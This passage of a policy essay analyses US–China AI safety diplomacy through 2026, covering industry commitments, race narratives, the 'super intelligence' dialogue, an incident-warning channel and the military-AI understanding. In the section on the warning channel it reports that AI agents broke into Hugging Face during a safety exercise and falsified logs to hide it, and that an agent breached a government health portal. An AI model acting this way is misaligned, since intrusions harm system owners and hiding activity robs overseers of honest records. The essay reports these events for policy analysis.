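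In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded leading developers to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 signatories, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed a Chinese set of commitments, which Singer found very similar to the Seoul text and in places identical. Signatories to both promised red teaming, more openness about what models can and cannot do, and staff responsible for safety at each company. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories also agreed to define dangers they will not accept and say what they will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and it covers open-source models.

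The Chinese pledges carry a little more weight than a company's word, because an industry alliance that works under a government ministry organised them. Singer points out that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations were later the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A foreign government might therefore treat such a pledge as an early sign of what Beijing will require. In February 2025 Chinese scientists and policy specialists, with state support, launched an association as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It proposed international co-operation to prevent serious risks.

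Chinese companies have been slower to disclose what they promised. Anthropic reports that only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological or nuclear dangers. Anthropic used these figures to argue for tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, so it had a reason to choose unflattering ones. But the other ten companies could have removed one of Anthropic's arguments by publishing their results, which would also have been better evidence than another pledge.

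### What each speaker gains

American companies began to use the Chinese threat early. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The following table shows who has told which story since then. It draws mainly on Transformer's account, and some of the possible gains it lists are inferences.

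| Speaker | Story | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chinese AI may prevail unless America builds faster | Data centres, government customers, freer use of copyrighted work |
| Palantir and Scale AI | America must win a military contest in AI | Defence contracts |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | California's safety bill would let China take the lead | Fewer rules for the companies it invests in |
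| Nvidia | America wins when the world uses its technology | More chip sales, including to China |
| Anthropic | Democracies need a lead of one to two years | Weaker Chinese competitors and protection from distillation |
| Chinese developers | A shortage of chips is holding them back | State support or permission to buy American chips |
| Critics of the race story | Beijing is not racing for dominance | More support for the regulation and dialogue they favour |

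People who profit from a story may still be telling the truth. Palantir would want defence contracts whether or not China was a grave military threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, shortly after he published his essay about the danger of losing to China, but he may have invested according to his beliefs. The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also paid for work at RAND and CSET, two of the institutions that Transformer says helped shape the Biden administration's ideas about the race.

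A better reason for suspicion is that companies use the same threat to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic argues that America must deny China chips to stay ahead, while Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. They cannot both be right about chips, and the threat from China does not show which of them is.

The story has been especially useful to opponents of regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies present safety rules as a handicap in a contest for national survival. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. The paper finds arms-race arguments against regulation in China as well, and blames such arguments for reducing international agreements to toothless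 statements of principle. If companies in each country can cite their rivals' freedom from rules, neither government has much reason to regulate first.

### Anthropic's two essays

Anthropic wants both a longer lead over China and more caution. It argues in its May essay that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington acts against chip smuggling, the use of overseas data centres and distillation. In a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would be afraid to regulate. With a large lead, Anthropic says, the United States could set rules for AI and would have more influence over safety in China.

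The first part of this argument is consistent with the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Hass doubts that Washington can produce such a lead, since he thinks the controls have strengthened China's drive to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing began this effort years before the controls. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Hass concedes that China always wanted to be self-reliant, but says the controls increased the scale and speed of its effort. Both could be right, because China's effort could grow quickly while its chipmakers still fall further behind Nvidia.

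Anthropic is less convincing in choosing which Chinese sources to trust. It believes executives who say they are desperately short of chips, but suspects that officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence Washington. The officials may well be, but an executive who hopes for government money or an American export licence also has a reason to exaggerate the shortage.

The larger problem is how the essay would read in Beijing. It predicts that more computing power will lead to better algorithms and a "durable lead in AI itself", and that America's advantage would give it leverage over China on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had already described a plan in which allied democracies would restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become democracies in return for the benefits of AI,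 or face a superior AI-equipped military. That plan is close to what Brundage and Werner think Chinese leaders fear most, an America that uses AI to threaten the Communist Party's rule. Anthropic says that it hopes for peaceful relations and supports talks with Chinese experts on safety. But Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind as an extension of American power, and if they see Anthropic the same way, they are unlikely to dismiss the essay as one company's opinion.

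In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which has a very different emphasis. It calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to co-ordinate its pace, and for global co-operation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. The two essays are compatible, because Amodei believes democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. In his view, the lead Anthropic wanted in May would make a slower pace safe.

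China would have to trust that American companies would use their lead to be more cautious and not to get further ahead. Evaluators inside the companies could provide some evidence if they reported publicly whether development had slowed, and if Chinese readers believed them. Anthropic also benefits if its American competitors slow down with it and its Chinese ones cannot get chips, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt Amodei even if he is sincere.

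## What have the United States and China agreed to tell each other?

Only governments can speak for what a state will do with AI. Since 2023, Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither has agreed to declare its chips, announce its training runs or admit inspectors. How far each step can reassure a rival depends on how much the state gives up by taking it, whether the rival can check it, and whether it concerns accidents or the state's ambitions.

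### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round of talks.

The American delegation wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems, and objected to China's misuse of AI. It had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over controls on technology exports. The Chinese delegation objected to those controls, and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The Americans therefore had no authority to settle Beijing's chief complaint. Biden dropped out of the presidential election two months later, which probably gave Beijing another reason to wait.

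Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI. In Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scholars and former officials had already discussed this idea in Track 2 dialogues. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting, so each can at least hold the other to what it wrote.

### AI joins the trade talks

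The formal dialogue did not resume until after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. This was easy to agree on because neither government had to discuss its own conduct. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the summit seemed "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency would take place before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

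The AI dialogue took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade talks, also handled AI. Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* reports that on the first day they discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry regards the dialogue as part of the trade mechanism and says the first session has already happened.

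The arrangement put the AI talks under two senior officials with access to their presidents, but it also exposed the talks to quarrels about tariffs and minerals. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI talks could stop too, much as Russia stopped sending missile data because of a dispute over Ukraine.

### Two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and the two governments then published the results of the meeting separately. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in English.

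| | White House, 25 September | Xinhua, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Its status | The countries "established" it | The countries "agreed to establish" it |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
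| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

Most of these differences are harmless. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, which fits the commerce ministry's account of a first session. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. The commerce ministry gave the deadline as the end of November.

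The choice between "SI" and "AI" could matter more. The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI". Zaobao reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked, said it respected the American wording, which is not a promise to adopt it. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, but researchers usually use it for a system far more capable than people. An official who did not want to report an accident could therefore argue that the system involved was too ordinary to cause an "SI incident". The Chinese phrase is broader, and might cover a criminal's use of a chatbot to plan an attack.

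The Americans moved slightly towards the Chinese wording. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit based relations on "fairness and reciprocity". In September the White House put "respect" before these, as Beijing does. The word has some meaning for a Communist Party that fears American AI might undermine its rule, but Washington gave up nothing by adding it.

The substance of the agreement was closer to what the United States wanted. China had long favoured broad rules for all countries, while the United States wanted something limited to safety and warnings. Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that on 28 September a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it had accepted the American approach. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, but that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly.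 Two days earlier, Trump had said that he did not want to "integrate" the two countries' AI development and wanted America to keep its advantage.

### What a warning has to pass through

Recent accidents suggest what the channel might be for. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent next breached a hospital in Shanghai, OpenAI would have to notice and tell the US government, which would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report. An American official would then need to know whom to call in Beijing, and both governments would have to trust each other with the details.

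Paul Triolo, the consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even a strict reporting duty would not help until a company knew what had happened. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The same delay in the Shanghai example would have given the Chinese authorities a week to reach their own conclusions.

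The two governments would also need to decide which reports to pass on. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them. Under Chan's standard, a government might not report an agent that entered a military network and damaged nothing, although this could frighten the other side more than a broken website. The governments could combine the two by reporting any intrusion into certain networks, and other incidents only if they did serious harm.

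Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning channel works better for accidents than for attacks, because a government that had ordered an attack might use the channel to disguise it as an accident.

Suppose that Beijing discovers an intrusion and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it was an accident. Suppose too that Washington sends a prompt notice after half of all accidents, since companies miss the rest, and after one attack in ten, as a disguise. If a notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to

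$$\frac{0.7\times0.5}{0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.1}\approx 92\%$$

If no notice arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident falls to about 56 per cent. An accident that nobody in America had noticed would therefore look more suspicious with the channel than without it. Better reporting by companies makes such silences rarer but more incriminating. If Washington gave notice of 90 per cent of accidents, silence would lower the chance of an accident to about 21 per cent. The country under attack therefore needs to be able to use the channel to ask what happened, and the other side needs time to find out before it has to answer.

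The channel needs people on duty. Triolo suggests technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Sisson says that if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical systems, word should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. The channel therefore needs both engineers who can understand an incident and officials who can reach those leaders at any hour.

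Triolo also thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that whether it survives would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. An American company that has to describe its worst mistake may worry that a Chinese competitor will see the description. A Chinese ministry may worry that the US government will publish its notice or use it to justify sanctions. The governments could agree on who may read a notice and how it may be used. For example, they could allow its use to stop an attack but not in a trade dispute.

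Very little of this is public. When the governments announced the channel, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what notices each side would give. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found similar gaps, with no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments may have settled some of this privately, and a threshold can work without being public, but companies cannot follow a reporting duty they do not know about.

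### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a slightly larger programme. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. He presented the dialogue as a way to prevent a misunderstanding, and warned that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he left open whether the incident channel was working yet.

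The exchange on testing would be the first official step to give either side technical knowledge. Each side would give up little if officials discussed only general good practice, and more if they shared their testing methods.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi both thought some safeguards would be good, "at least on a minimal basis". When a reporter asked what these might be, he said they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). In Shenzhen he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

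The most striking claim about the summit came a day later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports what Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November. He described the understanding in three ways:

- humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
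- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different promises. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the general's order would satisfy the third version, but the drones would break the first. Whether they broke the second would depend on what counted as a major action. "Involved" is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised over nuclear weapons, since a person who presses a button on a machine's advice is involved but may not be in control.

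The evidence for the understanding is Bessent's account. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with it, but he was talking about AI in general. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He supports the idea behind the understanding, but thinks that without clear rules about which decisions must stay with humans, commanders in wartime could come to rely on machine recommendations.

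It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. No separate session seems to have been publicly reported by late November, though the two governments may count the Shenzhen summit itself, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. China's commerce ministry did announce that the Board of Trade, which the presidents set up in May, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) reports that the summit will take place at a resort owned by Trump's family.

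### Chip controls three days before the summit

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The rule took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Bessent's department, the Treasury, was therefore restricting China's access to computing power while he was in charge of the AI dialogue.

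Bessent saw no contradiction because, he said, the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Washington still lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, though Bessent said that they had ordered few.

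China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. But Xi received Trump with unusual warmth, and the Chinese account of the summit promised more co-operation on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero explained this as an attempt to stop the controls from escalating by staying close to Trump. A quarrel over export controls helped end the AI talks after one meeting in 2024, but this time Beijing kept talking, at least in public.

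The controls cost American companies sales, so Beijing has more reason to take them seriously than anything Washington has promised in the dialogue. They show that the United States wants to stay ahead, but not what it would do with a large lead. A government that only feared Chinese cyberattacks might impose the same controls as one that hoped to dominate China. A Chinese official who already suspected the United States of seeking dominance would find no evidence to the contrary in the dialogue.

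### Mostly cheap, mostly about accidents

| Step | What it has cost | What the other side can check | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside and Geneva, 2023–24 | Officials' time | Whether talks take place | Accidents and misuse, with a quarrel over chips |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Almost nothing | Nothing about how either side commands its weapons | Accidental nuclear war |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Nothing | Whether talks follow | Mainly misuse by criminals and terrorists |
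| SI Dialogue, September 2026 | Very little so far | Whether it meets, but not whether officials are candid | Risks and benefits in general |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing until someone uses it | A notice, against the victim's own records | Accidents, and perhaps attacks |
| Exchange of testing methods, planned | Some technical knowledge, if the exchange is serious | Whether the methods work | Unsafe models |
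| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Machines starting or widening a war |

The incident channel has the best chance of becoming a meaningful signal of good faith. A government that promptly reported an embarrassing accident would reveal a weakness it could have tried to hide, and the other side could check the report against what it found on its own computers. The channel's first use will therefore be better evidence than the decision to create it.

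The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding limit what machines may decide. A president could still personally order a strike that AI had helped to plan, even one that could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, without breaking either promise. The promises therefore address the danger of accidental war much better than the fear that a rival will deliberately seek dominance.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations allow. He said co-operation is harder because China, though behind the United States, is near enough to believe it can catch up. Sisson does not expect a breakthrough either, but she thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Triolo expects an incident channel to be useful in a crisis. Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks the most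 realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each side sees the risks.

McGuire himself says that the dialogue could build confidence and help each government understand the dangers, so his disagreement with Triolo is about whether small steps lead to larger ones. The record so far supports McGuire's low expectations for the near term. After Geneva, the governments took more than two years to hold another formal dialogue, and they still have not published the basic rules of the channel. Europe needed 11 years and a change of Soviet policy to move from voluntary notices of military exercises to inspections. But modest notices can last through bad years, as they did in Europe, and Triolo claims no more than that for the incident channel.

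The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2026 that the governments use the dialogue to prepare for verification. This could be useful even if neither side was ready to accept limits on its AI. Trade officials would need engineers to do the work. The new controls would make joint research on advanced chips awkward, but the engineers could start with simpler equipment such as cameras and seals. Better tools may take until the 2030s, so governments that wait for a political agreement before developing them may have to sign it without a reliable way to check compliance.
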